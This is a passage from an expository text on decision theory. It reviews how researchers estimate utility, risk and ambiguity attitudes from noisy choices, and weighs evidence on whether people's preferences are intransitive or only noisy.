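3. Continue in the same way to obtain x₃ and x₄.

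Let w be the weight she gives to having the second disease, and 1 − w the weight she gives to the first. Her first answer means that

w × u(x₁) + (1 − w) × u(2) = w × u(6) + (1 − w) × u(5)

which rearranges to

w × (u(x₁) − u(6)) = (1 − w) × (u(5) − u(2))

Her second answer gives

w × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) = (1 − w) × (u(5) − u(2))

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. Dividing by w leaves

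u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(6)

The weight cancels, so the two steps have the same utility whatever w is. The researcher doesn't need to know the probability, and can describe it only as "probably". But the method assumes that w stays the same across questions. In theories where the weight depends on which result is better, the two reference outcomes, here 2 and 5 years, must be either both below or both above all the values being measured.

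The average answers from 41 people were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years, so going from 6 years to 11.3 was worth about as much to them as going from 23.1 to 31.5. With these utilities, researchers can then use ordinary lotteries to find the weights. Twenty of the participants stated what chance of living x₄ years, with 6 years otherwise, would be as good as x₁, x₂ or x₃ years for certain. People who take probabilities at face value would say 25%, 50% and 75%. The average answers were 53.5%, 69.8% and 87.5%. A weight of p^g, with g about 2, fits these answers. Wakker and Deneffe suspect that part of this gap arises because people pay more attention to probabilities when asked to state one.

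Wakker and Deneffe ran a similar experiment with money. Using the tradeoff method, they found no significant difference between the utility curves for money and for years of life, but the answers to the probability questions showed much more risk aversion for years of life. An analyst relying on expected utility would have concluded from those answers that the curve for years of life bends more. Wakker and Deneffe attribute the difference to how people respond to probabilities.

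The method is demanding because people have to compare two gambles in every question. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so errors accumulate. If the errors are independent and equally large, the ninth value has three times the error of the first. Of the 54 people who began the life experiment, the researchers excluded 13, most for answers that were incomplete or made no sense. Across both experiments, 16 people may have avoided the thinking by adding the same amount each time.

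The algebra also works for qualitative outcomes, but step 1 needs an outcome that makes the two gambles exactly equal, and a list of four medical outcomes may not contain one. Fixed outcomes can still show which of two steps is larger. Take two treatments whose results depend on the same uncertain event:

- Treatment X brings moderate improvement if the event happens and no improvement otherwise.
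- Treatment Y brings slight improvement if it happens and a little less pain otherwise.

Suppose a patient chooses X, but switches to Y when "complete recovery" replaces "moderate" and "major improvement" replaces "slight". Then the step from slight to moderate improvement must be worth more to her than the step from major improvement to complete recovery, whatever weight she gives the event. Repeating this for other pairs of steps would narrow the range of possible values without measuring them exactly.

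### Comparing differences without any risk

A simpler way to remove probability is to ask people directly how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) tested whether this gives the same utilities as the tradeoff method. The tradeoff method first gave an amount t₁ above 5,000 French francs. Students then named the amount they would prefer to t₁ as strongly as they preferred t₁ to 5,000 francs, and continued upwards in the same way.

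| Step | Tradeoff method, average (francs) | Strength-of-preference judgements, average (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences was statistically significant among the 47 students, but this doesn't show that the methods agree. The judgements gave a higher average at every step after the first, and the gap was 12% by the last step. The students also varied widely, and the researchers found nothing significant when they analysed them individually. Agreement across the group doesn't show that any one student's judgements match her choices.

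To check that students weren't using the same rule of thumb for both methods, Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 34 of them what sure amounts they considered as good as various lotteries. When the better prize had a one-in-three chance, the utilities from these answers matched those from the other two methods. When it had a two-in-three chance, the utilities matched only after the researchers treated that chance as 51%, a figure taken from earlier studies and applied to everyone.

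This method works for items that have no amounts. A patient can say whether moving from slight to moderate improvement matters more to her than moving from moderate to major. If the person in the first table says it does, her g must be below about 1.45. The method assumes that such judgements correspond to differences in utility. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that most economists consider these judgements meaningless because they rest on introspection rather than observed choices.

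Bujold, Seak and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys*, measured strength of preference from choices alone. Two monkeys chose between sure amounts of juice that differed by 0.02 to 0.06 ml. The researchers inferred how much a monkey valued the extra juice at each level from how reliably it picked the larger amount. The same reasoning could apply to holidays and laptops, but only if choice noise depends on the difference in value. If it depends on the ratio, as in the formula for pears and grapes, choices between sure options do not reduce the uncertainty about g.

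Bujold and colleagues also review human studies, whose results conflict. In one, patients judged differences between numbers of days with migraine, and the utilities inferred from these judgments matched those from risky choices once the researchers allowed for probability weighting. Most studies that measure riskless utility through choices between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later find a mismatch, even after this adjustment. Those choices also depend on how people feel about waiting.

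### Why ambiguity attitude can still be estimated

Ambiguity attitude avoids the problem because an experimenter can measure it by comparing two lotteries with the same prize. When the experimenter hides half of the information about a 50% chance, a person with β = 0.65 treats it as about a 34% chance. She accepts that lottery as often as one with a known 34% chance of the same prize, whatever the prize is worth to her.

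Weighting doesn't change this result. If the experimenter hides a share A of the information and she weights the adjusted probability by a power g, the lottery is worth

(0.5 − βA/2)^g × u(i)

and raising this to the power 1/g gives

(0.5 − βA/2) × u(i)^(1/g)

The change in the item's value leaves β unchanged. This assumes that people weight an adjusted probability as they do a known one. The estimates also describe only chances centred on 50%, since every ambiguous lottery in the task was centred there. A person might respond differently to vague information about a small chance.

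Because β is separate from the item values, Korem and colleagues could compare it across money and health. The slopes linking the two were 0.76 in person (89% interval 0.63 to 0.91) and 0.37 online (0.29 to 0.44). Both slopes are clearly positive, but the intervals don't overlap, so the size of the link is uncertain. Online participants saw each lottery half as often, which may have flattened the slope by making the estimates of β for money noisier. The link was stronger among people who had undergone major surgery, which the researchers take as a sign that experiencing the outcomes shapes how people handle ambiguity.

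### Risk attitude depends on how researchers measure it

If people had a single, stable risk attitude, a researcher could measure it with money and use it to correct the medical values. The evidence is against this shortcut. Zhou and Hey (2017), in *Context matters*, measured the risk attitudes of 96 people using four methods:

- ordered lists of choices, where one option steadily improves and people mark where they switch;
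- separate pairwise choices in no particular order;
- a slider for setting the sure amount that is as good as a lottery;
- dividing tokens between two possible events, where people receive only what they put on the event that happens.

The table converts their results for a power curve under expected utility into the exponent α. The last column gives the sure amount, calculated from α, that would be as good as an even chance of £5 or £15, which is worth £10 on average.

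| Method | Questions per person | Median α | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered lists | 48 | 0.83 | £9.77 |
| Slider | 54 | 0.67 | £9.56 |
| Pairwise choices | 80 | 0.47 | £9.28 |
| Dividing tokens | 81 | −0.05 | £8.59 |

The typical person would give up 23p to avoid the risk according to the ordered lists, and £1.41 according to the token method. Zhou and Hey suggest that dividing tokens encourages caution because people try to avoid large differences between the possible payments.

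The methods also rank people differently by risk aversion. Within each method, risk estimates made with and without probability weighting had correlations of 0.77 to 0.92. When the method changed but the model stayed the same, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.51. The lowest was between ordered lists and separate pairwise choices, even though people choose between two lotteries in both. These figures exclude 20 people for whom at least one estimate failed. Some of the difference between methods may come from noise in people's choices, which can bias estimates of risk attitude.

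Some of the caution that ordered lists measure may also come from confusion about the task. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 economics students make risky choices before and after 24 unpaid practice rounds with dice. Students who made mistakes when recording their practice results for the ordered lists tended to choose more cautiously afterwards. Mistakes had no such effect in a simpler task, where students picked one gamble from five or six.

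## How well are values recovered from noisy choices?

We can test a method for estimating values by checking whether it predicts choices that the researcher held back, whether it ranks the options correctly, and whether its numbers are accurate. For example, if one outcome has twice the estimated value of another, it should be worth twice as much to the person.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose Ana takes the holiday over the laptop 51% of the time and a fitted model predicts 49%. The model ranks the two options in the wrong order, but its predictions are almost as good as they could be. If a patient treats a 50% chance as if it were 25%, a model that assumes she uses the stated probabilities can rank her outcomes correctly and predict her choices well, yet misjudge how much more she values one outcome than another.

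Researchers can test predictions using real choices alone. To test the numbers they need the true values, which nobody knows for real people.

### Simulating people whose values are known

A recovery study gets around this by simulating the people:

1. Give each simulated person true values and a true amount of choice noise.
2. Simulate her answers to the questions that real participants will face.
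3. Fit the model to those answers alone.
4. Compare the fitted values with the true ones.
5. Repeat with more noise, fewer questions, and people who break the model's assumptions.

A high correlation in step 4 does not show that a method recovers the size of the differences between items. If a method shrinks every difference by half, its estimates still correlate perfectly with the true values. Jaffré and colleagues' simulations, for example, recovered people's average values well but the spread between items poorly. Step 5 matters because a model that succeeds on data generated under its own assumptions may fail when those assumptions are wrong.

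### What the simulations of the Estimated Value model show

Korem and colleagues ran simulations for the narrower purpose of checking whether the Estimated Value model had beaten the power curve only because it has more free parameters. They simulated people who chose according to a power curve, each with their own risk and ambiguity attitudes, and added normally distributed noise to each choice, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Then they fitted both models and compared their predictive scores. The table shows which model scored better.

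| Simulated people | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Power curve | Estimated Value | Estimated Value |
| 60 | not run | Estimated Value | Estimated Value |
| 120 | not run | not run | Estimated Value |
| 300 | not run | not run | Estimated Value |

The power curve was the true model in all seven simulations, but it won the model comparison in only one. Korem and colleagues interpret this in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their Methods, they say that a win for the Estimated Value model, which has free values, on data generated by a curve would suggest that the scoring penalizes extra parameters too little, risking overfitting. By that standard, six of the seven results point to this risk. In their Discussion, they say that the curve's win at low noise shows that the penalty works, and that the other six results show that the Estimated Value model adapts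 better to noisy data.

Differences in how the two models handle noise could also explain the results. On a power curve, the dollar amounts and α fix the size of the values, so only γ can represent how consistently someone chooses. The prior for γ puts 95% of its weight between 0.61 and 1.63. In the Estimated Value model, the values can be any size, and doubling them all has the same effect as doubling γ, so the model can fit people who are much more or less consistent than that range of γ implies.

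This difference may have helped the Estimated Value model with the real choices too. A risk-averse person on the power curve can't value $5 at more than 5, but the free values for $5 averaged 7.22 among in-person participants. With γ near 1, larger values mean more consistent choices. So some of the model's advantage may come from fitting people's consistency better rather than from finding a better shape for their values. Refitting the curve with a wider prior for γ would test this.

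Korem and colleagues compared only predictive scores, so a researcher would have to check the recovered values to tell whether the Estimated Value model is overfitting or usefully adaptable. For a simulated person with α = 0.7, $25 is worth 3.09 times as much as $5. A usefully adaptable model should estimate such ratios at least as accurately as the curve does and still predict better on fresh choices by the same simulated people, while an overfitting model should do worse than the curve on both. The same check would show whether the model underestimates the value of the largest prize, as its prior might cause it to do.

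### Noise that favours neither option can still mislead

*Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) distinguishes two sources of inconsistency. People make mistakes when they respond, and their risk attitudes vary from one occasion to the next. Even if both kinds of variation are symmetric, together they can make a mostly risk-averse person look risk seeking.

In their example, a person chooses between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. Her α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, so it averages 0.9, and she prefers the sure $5 60% of the time. The logistic rule, with γ = 1, then adds mistakes.

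| α on that occasion | Value of the gamble | Value of the sure $5 | Chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.26 | 1.90 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 3.97 | 4.26 | 43% |
| 1.4 | 12.56 | 9.52 | 95% |

Overall she gambles 53% of the time. When she prefers the sure money, she prefers it only slightly, so she often picks the gamble by mistake. Her preference for the gamble can be strong, and then she rarely makes a mistake.

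Treating item values as free parameters doesn't remove the difficulty. The Estimated Value model, fitted to her 53%, would give an estimate that $10 is worth slightly more than twice as much to her as $5. That is true of her values averaged over all occasions, but on most occasions $10 is worth less than twice as much to her.

Bhatia and Loomes also tested recovery on simulated people whose average α ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When the fitted model allowed for both sources of inconsistency, the typical estimate was close to the true value. When it allowed only for mistakes, very risk-averse people looked less risk averse than they were, and people with an average α of 1, 1.1 or 1.2 looked risk averse. In separate simulations, people who on average took probabilities at face value appeared to overweight small probabilities. Collecting more choices would not remove these biases, because they arise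 when the model assumes the wrong kind of noise.

Comparisons between people can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one person takes the gamble in the example 53% of the time and another takes it 47% of the time. If only the first person's risk attitude varies, their average α is about 0.9 and the second person's is about 0.95, so the first person is more risk averse despite gambling more often.

### More risk aversion can predict more gambling

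The usual combination of a utility curve and a logistic rule has another flaw, which Apesteguia and Ballester (2014), in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion*, analyse. They use the curve

u(x) = (1 − e^(−rx)) / r

where a higher r means more risk aversion and r = 0 stands for u(x) = x. In one of their examples, a person chooses between 2 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 21. With a sensitivity of 2, the formula gives these chances of gambling:

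| r | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.13 | 40% |
| 0.32 | 31% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 49% |

As r rises, the utilities of all the outcomes move closer together, and eventually the two options differ so little that the logistic rule gives each a nearly 50% chance. An analyst who sees someone gamble 40% of the time can't tell whether r is 0.13 or 1. The model also can't fit someone who always refuses this gamble, because no value of r lowers the probability of gambling much below a third.

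Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, with the two most widely used families of utility curve, whenever one option is clearly riskier than the other, the predicted chance of choosing it rises as risk aversion increases beyond a certain level. The effect can be small. For a choice between $5 and a 50% chance of $12, with a simple power curve and γ = 1, the chance of gambling falls to 36% as α drops to about 0.3, then rises to only 38% as α approaches zero.

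If all the noise is in the risk attitude itself, a more risk-averse person always has a lower chance of choosing the riskier option. But Bhatia and Loomes point out that this kind of noise alone would never lead someone to choose an option that is plainly worse than the alternative, though real people sometimes do.

Another remedy, called contextual utility, divides the difference between two options by the range of utilities in that pair. Apesteguia and Ballester find that it fixes the problem for some comparisons but not all. Drichoutis and Lusk (2014), in *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk*, compared it with two other noise rules, using lottery choices by 84 Greek students. The estimated risk preferences varied drastically with the noise rule and the theory of choice, though the estimates under expected utility changed least. The model that predicted best,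 including on held-out data, used contextual utility and treated the choices as a mixture of expected utility and probability weighting. Good predictions are some evidence for a noise rule, but they don't show that the estimated risk attitudes are right.

### Choices and stated values

A researcher can ask someone to state the sure amount they consider as good as a lottery, instead of offering a choice. In many experiments, more people choose the safer option than their stated amounts imply. Some psychologists conclude that people have no stable preferences, and some economists conclude that one of the methods is biased.

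O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that neither conclusion follows from the gap alone. Suppose a 50% chance of $30 is worth exactly $12 to someone, and we offer her $14 instead. Her responses include normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of $4 when she chooses and $2 when she states what the lottery is worth to her. She chooses the $14 about 69% of the time, but states an amount below $14 about 84% of the time. If the lottery is worth $16 to her, the figures are 31% and 16%. She therefore looks less risk averse when choosing than when stating an amount in the first case, and more risk averse in the second, although in each case her preference is the same for both tasks.

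If a person's preferences are stable and the noise in their choices is symmetric, their two percentages must fall on the same side of 50%. The same holds for a group if its members' preferences are also symmetric around their average and unrelated to the noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to two collections of experiments.

| Collection | Experiments | On opposite sides of 50% | Opposite by more than chance would explain |
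|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier literature | 323 | 45% | 20% |
| Two recent studies | 424 | 23% | 12% |

Most of the experiments are therefore compatible with stable preferences, but the test is weak. The two recent studies recorded both choices and stated amounts from the same people, which allowed a stronger test. Assuming that preferences and noise are normally distributed, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. The differences had no consistent direction overall, as people seemed more risk averse in choices than in stated amounts when the lottery had two outcomes, but less so when it had three. Some rejections may have occurred only because the distributions are not normal.

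A related dispute concerns violations of independence, the condition that Allais's problem tests. Suppose someone chooses between $8 for certain and an 80% chance of $10, and then between a 25% chance of $8 and a 20% chance of $10. The second pair divides every probability in the first by four, so a person who follows expected utility has the same preference in both. People often take the $8 in the first pair and the chance of $10 in the second, a pattern economists call the common ratio effect.

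Noise can be mistaken for this effect. If the sure $8 has an expected utility 2 units higher than the alternative and γ = 1, an expected utility maximizer chooses it 88% of the time. Dividing the probabilities by four cuts the difference to 0.5, and she then chooses the $8 option 62% of the time. To avoid this bias, McGranaghan and colleagues asked people to state amounts instead of making choices, and found no systematic effect.

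Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that common kinds of noise can bias stated amounts too. They propose counting a violation only when the majority choice changes, so a majority that falls from 88% to 62% would not count. By this standard, 41% of 143 earlier studies show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, the effect and its reverse each occur 10% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid suggest that earlier researchers mostly tested lotteries that tend to produce the effect.

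They prove that their test is unbiased under several models of noise, but it can be wrong under others. Bhatia and Loomes simulated a person who takes probabilities at face value on average, but whose weighting varies and who also makes mistakes. Her majority choice switches between these two pairs, and although the majorities are narrow, the test would report a violation.

### Estimating a utility function of any shape

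If an assumed curve can bias the results, one option is to estimate the shape as well. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, do this for choices between lotteries over money:

1. List every amount that appears in any lottery and give each an unknown utility, with 0 for the lowest and 1 for the highest.
2. For each question, apply the logistic rule to the difference in expected utility between the two lotteries, divided by σ, the amount of noise.
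3. Find the utilities and the σ that make the person's actual choices most likely.

Chen and Liu also require that more money is never worse, that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and that the utility curve is not too steep. Under these conditions the problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best fit without stopping at a worse one. The method joins the estimated points with straight lines.

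Requiring only that more is never worse means using non-negative increments, as the Estimated Value model does. Without this requirement, each outcome has a separate value, and the values can fall in any order. Neither version needs the distances between amounts, so both could in principle handle qualitative outcomes.

Chen and Liu prove that with K choices and N amounts, the error in the estimated values is proportional to √(N/K). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many choices, and keeping the same accuracy with twice as many amounts takes twice as many choices. The guarantee applies to utilities divided by σ, because choices don't determine the two separately unless a scale is fixed.

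Recovering values also requires lotteries that differ enough from each other. Suppose every question offered a sure slight improvement against a 50% chance of something better. Adding 1 to the value of slight improvement and 2 to the value of every better outcome would leave every predicted choice unchanged, so no number of answers could determine the values. Korem and colleagues avoided this by varying the chance.

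Chen and Liu's simulations are a better guide than the theorem to how many choices are enough in practice. The theorem's bound includes a factor larger than 10^87 with the settings they used. With 200 possible amounts, the largest error in the simulations, averaged over 30 runs, was as follows.

| Choices | Sufficiently varied lotteries | Redundant lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
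| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The true values on this scale run only from 0 to 0.1. Even after 1,000 choices, the largest error is bigger than the difference in value between winning nothing and winning the top prize of $100,000. But the simulated person was so inconsistent that they would choose the $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. Chen and Liu cite evidence that real people are consistent in about 75–85% of risky choices, so the method should need far fewer choices from them.

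In other simulations with 50 amounts, the shape requirements reduced the number of choices needed, though the true curve had the assumed shape. Chen and Liu found that the error shrank towards zero when they estimated σ but barely changed when they fixed σ at the wrong value. This is partly because the measure of error divides the utilities by σ, so a wrong σ produces an error even when the curve has exactly the right shape.

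The simulated noise always had the form the method assumes. Chen and Liu say the estimates may lose efficiency when the noise has a different form, but Bhatia and Loomes's recovery study suggests that the wrong noise model can cause a worse problem, a bias that remains however many choices a person makes.

### How many comparisons does an ordering need?

Some researchers avoid choosing a noise formula by assuming only strong stochastic transitivity, the strictest of the three forms of stochastic transitivity. Their model then contains only an order of the options and a choice probability for each pair, so it has no values to recover.

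Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2017) worked out how much data this takes in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*. If there are n items and each pair is compared once, the best possible method estimates the choice probabilities with an average squared error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is the same rate as for the Bradley-Terry model when that model is true, so dropping its formula requires surprisingly little extra data. Keeping the formula can lead to larger errors, because some strongly transitive patterns are so far from any Bradley-Terry model that its error never shrinks to zero.

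The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of items, not the number of pairs. Going from 100 items to 200 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900 but only about doubles the comparisons needed.

The method that achieves this rate must search through possible orderings of the items, which quickly becomes impractical. Shah and colleagues analysed a faster method, but its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A small average error doesn't guarantee the right order, since swapping two items that each win about half of their comparisons barely changes the estimated probabilities. Both methods also depend on strong transitivity, which people's choices often violate.

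## Are people's preferences really intransitive, or only noisy?

The methods described so far all put options in a consistent order, yet people often choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Psychologists and economists have argued since 1969 over whether these cycles reflect real intransitive preferences or only noise in choices based on transitive ones. A method that assumes transitivity loses nothing if the cycles are only noise, but it misdescribes what people want if their preferences really are cyclic.

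### Tversky's gambles

Amos Tversky, a psychologist, designed five gambles to produce a cycle. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, list them with the prizes converted to 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
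| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

The chances of winning for neighbouring gambles differ by only 1 in 24, which is hard to see on a picture of a wheel. Someone who ignores this small difference will choose by the prize, taking a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the difference in chances between a and e is too large to ignore, so the same person may choose e over a, which completes a cycle.

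Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most likely to choose intransitively. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between to stop them remembering their earlier answers. He counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time, so he was testing weak stochastic transitivity. According to *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024), almost all of the participants violated it at least once.

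Chance alone can produce violations of transitivity. Suppose someone has no preference between any of the gambles and picks at random. Ignoring ties, the majority choices among any three gambles form a cycle a quarter of the time. Five gambles contain ten sets of three, and at least one set forms a cycle in about 88% of experiments.

Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and the standard significance test gives wrong answers for such hypotheses. With the correct test, only one of the violations was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis.

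The reanalysis didn't settle the matter. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used Bayesian methods to compare several models of the same data, and the results favored Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out the model they consider most plausible, in which a person switches between transitive orders.

### Switching between transitive orders

In their example, a student offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places on three days each week. She always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day.

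| Day | Order, nearest first | Alumni centre or library | Library or coffee shop | Coffee shop or alumni centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre, library, coffee shop | alumni centre | library | alumni centre |
| Wednesday | library, coffee shop, alumni centre | library | library | coffee shop |
| Friday | coffee shop, alumni centre, library | alumni centre | coffee shop | coffee shop |

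These are the three rotating orders from He and Natenzon's example. So over many weeks, each choice splits two thirds to one third, and the majorities form a cycle. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although she has a transitive order every day and never makes a mistake.

A model of this kind is called a mixture model. It allows any set of transitive orders, each holding any share of the time, but it still limits what the choice frequencies can be. Take the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". A transitive order can make one or two of them true, but never all three and never none. Averaging over orders therefore gives

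1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is the triangle inequality. The adviser's frequencies add up to exactly 2, so she satisfies it. A second adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. He satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but he picks C over A 30% of the time, so his sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which no mixture of transitive orders can produce.

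Ana's second table, where each item beat the next one around a circle in 14 of 20 choices, also gives a sum of 2.1. But with only 20 choices per pair, the sum has a standard error of about 0.18, so her answers are compatible with a mixture. For up to five options, choice frequencies fit some mixture of strict orders if and only if every three options satisfy the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues could therefore test the whole model at once, allowing for sampling error.

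When they applied the test to Tversky's eight participants, six had frequencies that broke the inequality, but only one did so significantly, with another on the borderline (p = 0.05). They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two sets of gambles. In one set, all the gambles had the same average payoff. In the other, the prizes were gift certificates for things such as 15 sandwiches, 40 film rentals or seven paperbacks. Each student ranked these prizes beforehand, and higher-ranked prizes came with smaller chances of winning.

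| Gambles | Students outside the triangle inequality | Significantly outside | Circular triples, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, updated | 4 of 18 | 1 | 11% |
| Equal average payoff | 8 of 18 | 1 | 12% |
| Gift certificates | 6 of 18 | 0 | 3% |

The same student accounts for both significant results. The last column treats each student's answers as 20 rounds of all ten pairs and gives the share of triples within a round that were circular. For someone choosing at random, it would be 25%. The students' choices were circular much less often for gift certificates than for cash, perhaps because they cared more about which prize they got than about a dollar or two.

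However, a count of circular triples is a poor test. One of the significant results came with 29 circular triples, but in 12 cases a student had more than 29 and their choices were still compatible with the mixture model.

Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences. To check that their test could detect violations, they simulated 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that violated the inequality, and the test detected 77% of them. They drew these sets at random from all possible violations, so the 77% is weak evidence of how well the test detects people who have a preference cycle but answer noisily. Someone with a fixed cycle who errs 35% of the time on every pair has choice probabilities that sum to 1.95, which satisfies the inequality, so they would pass the test even with unlimited data.

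### When errors differ between pairs

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist, replied that people with transitive preferences can also violate the triangle inequality if they make mistakes, which the mixture model assumes they never do. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give a version of his argument in which someone always prefers A to B and B to C, and A to C, but chooses the wrong option 5% of the time between A and B, 5% between B and C, and 25% between A and C.

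| Statement | How often choices agree with it |
|---|---|
| A over B | 95% |
| B over C | 95% |
| C over A | 25% |
| Sum | 2.15 |

The sum is above 2, so this person violates the triangle inequality even though they have a single transitive order that never changes. The pattern breaks strong stochastic transitivity, so a Bradley-Terry model could not produce it. But real choices often break that condition too, as with the differently shaped rectangles.

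*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) also gives an example of the opposite failure. A person's preferences follow a cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle another third, and a transitive order the rest of the time. The two cycles cancel out, leaving choice frequencies of 67%, 67% and 33%. These satisfy both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, although the person's preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

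Birnbaum's solution is to ask each question twice in the same short session. His true-and-error model assumes that a person's preference stays fixed within a session and can change only between sessions, so that any reversal within a session is a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is e, a reversal requires one right answer and one wrong one:

chance of a reversal = 2 × e × (1 − e)

Suppose someone answers "A, A" in 61% of sessions, "B, B" in 21%, and reverses in the other 18%. Then the error rate e must be 10%. If p is the share of sessions in which she truly prefers A, she answers "A, A" with probability 0.81p + 0.01(1 − p), which equals 61% when p is 75%. We can therefore use repeated answers to separate changes of mind from mistakes, which we could not do using only the overall 70% frequency of choosing A.

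With three pairs, the model estimates how often each complete pattern of preferences holds, including the two circular ones. The adviser would give the same transitive pattern twice in one day and perhaps a different one the next day. Someone whose preferences are really circular would give circular answers twice in the same session more often than mistakes would explain.

Birnbaum tested 22 people over 30 sessions, using gambles with three equally likely prizes designed by Butler and Pogrebna. In one set of three, the prizes in pounds were:

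- X: 15, 15 or 3
- Y: 10, 10 or 10
- Z: 27, 5 or 5

If people play the gambles independently, X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X five times in nine. Anyone who always chooses the gamble more likely to beat the other will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle. Most participants' answers were consistent with transitivity, but seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time.

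Fourteen participants also changed their preferences over the course of the study, so their successive choices lacked the independence that the statistical test of Regenwetter and colleagues requires. If people remember their earlier answer and repeat it, Birnbaum's model underestimates how often they make mistakes and can classify a repeated mistake as a true preference.

### Gambles built for each person

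Researchers may also find few cycles because they give everyone the same gambles. Gambles that produce a cycle in one person may not produce one in another who values money differently. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, therefore measured 54 students individually and built gambles for each.

They began with the tradeoff method, which gave each student six amounts of money separated by steps of equal utility. On average these were €20, €33, €45.50, €60.90, €75.60 and €90.40. They then combined the amounts into sets of three options. One set looks like this with the average amounts, when three events are equally likely:

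| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €75.60 | €75.60 | €45.50 |
| B | €45.50 | €90.40 | €60.90 |
| C | €60.90 | €60.90 | €75.60 |

A is two steps better than B in event 1 and one step worse in each of the other two events. Likewise, B is two steps better than C in one event and one step worse in the other two, and so is C compared with A. A person who adds up the steps is indifferent among all three. A person who gives extra weight to large differences, as regret theory supposes, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

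In separate questions, 35 of the 50 students left after exclusions gave extra weight to large differences, so regret theory predicted circular choices for most of them. Yet across 14 sets of options, only 6% to 20% of students made circular choices, about 10% on average. When Baillon and colleagues simulated people who follow regret theory but make mistakes, at least 25% of the simulated choices were circular, and about 50% were under the more realistic settings. The students also made circular choices less often in the predicted direction (4%) than in the reverse direction (6%).

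Among the students the theories predicted were most likely to cycle, those with stronger tendencies had more cycles, but nobody had more than three out of 14. Prospect theory, which is transitive, predicted the choices better. The experiment is good evidence against the theories it tested, but it doesn't rule out cycles with other causes, such as the habit of ignoring small differences in probability that Tversky's gambles rely on.

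### What response times add

The disagreement persists partly because researchers can't use choice frequencies to separate preferences from noise without making an assumption about the noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also use the time people take to choose. Their method extends the one in *Time Will Tell* to preferences that may be cyclic.

The model starts from a strength-of-preference function v(x, y), which is positive if the person prefers x to y. At each choice, noise raises or lowers this strength, and the person takes x if the result is positive and y if it is negative. The noise distribution can have any shape and can differ from pair to pair, as long as its mean is zero. The model also assumes that the person chooses faster when the result is further from zero.

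For a given pair, let p(x) be how often the person chooses x, and F(x, t) the share of those x choices that take no more than t seconds. Define p(y) and F(y, t) in the same way for y. The theorem says that the person prefers x to y, or is indifferent, if

p(x) × F(x, t) ≥ p(y) × F(y, t) for every time t

and strictly prefers x if the left side is also larger for some t. In words, whatever deadline we set, the person has chosen x at least as often as y by then.

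The proof is short:

1. A choice takes less than t seconds when the momentary preference is stronger than some level s. The level is the same whether the person chooses x or y.
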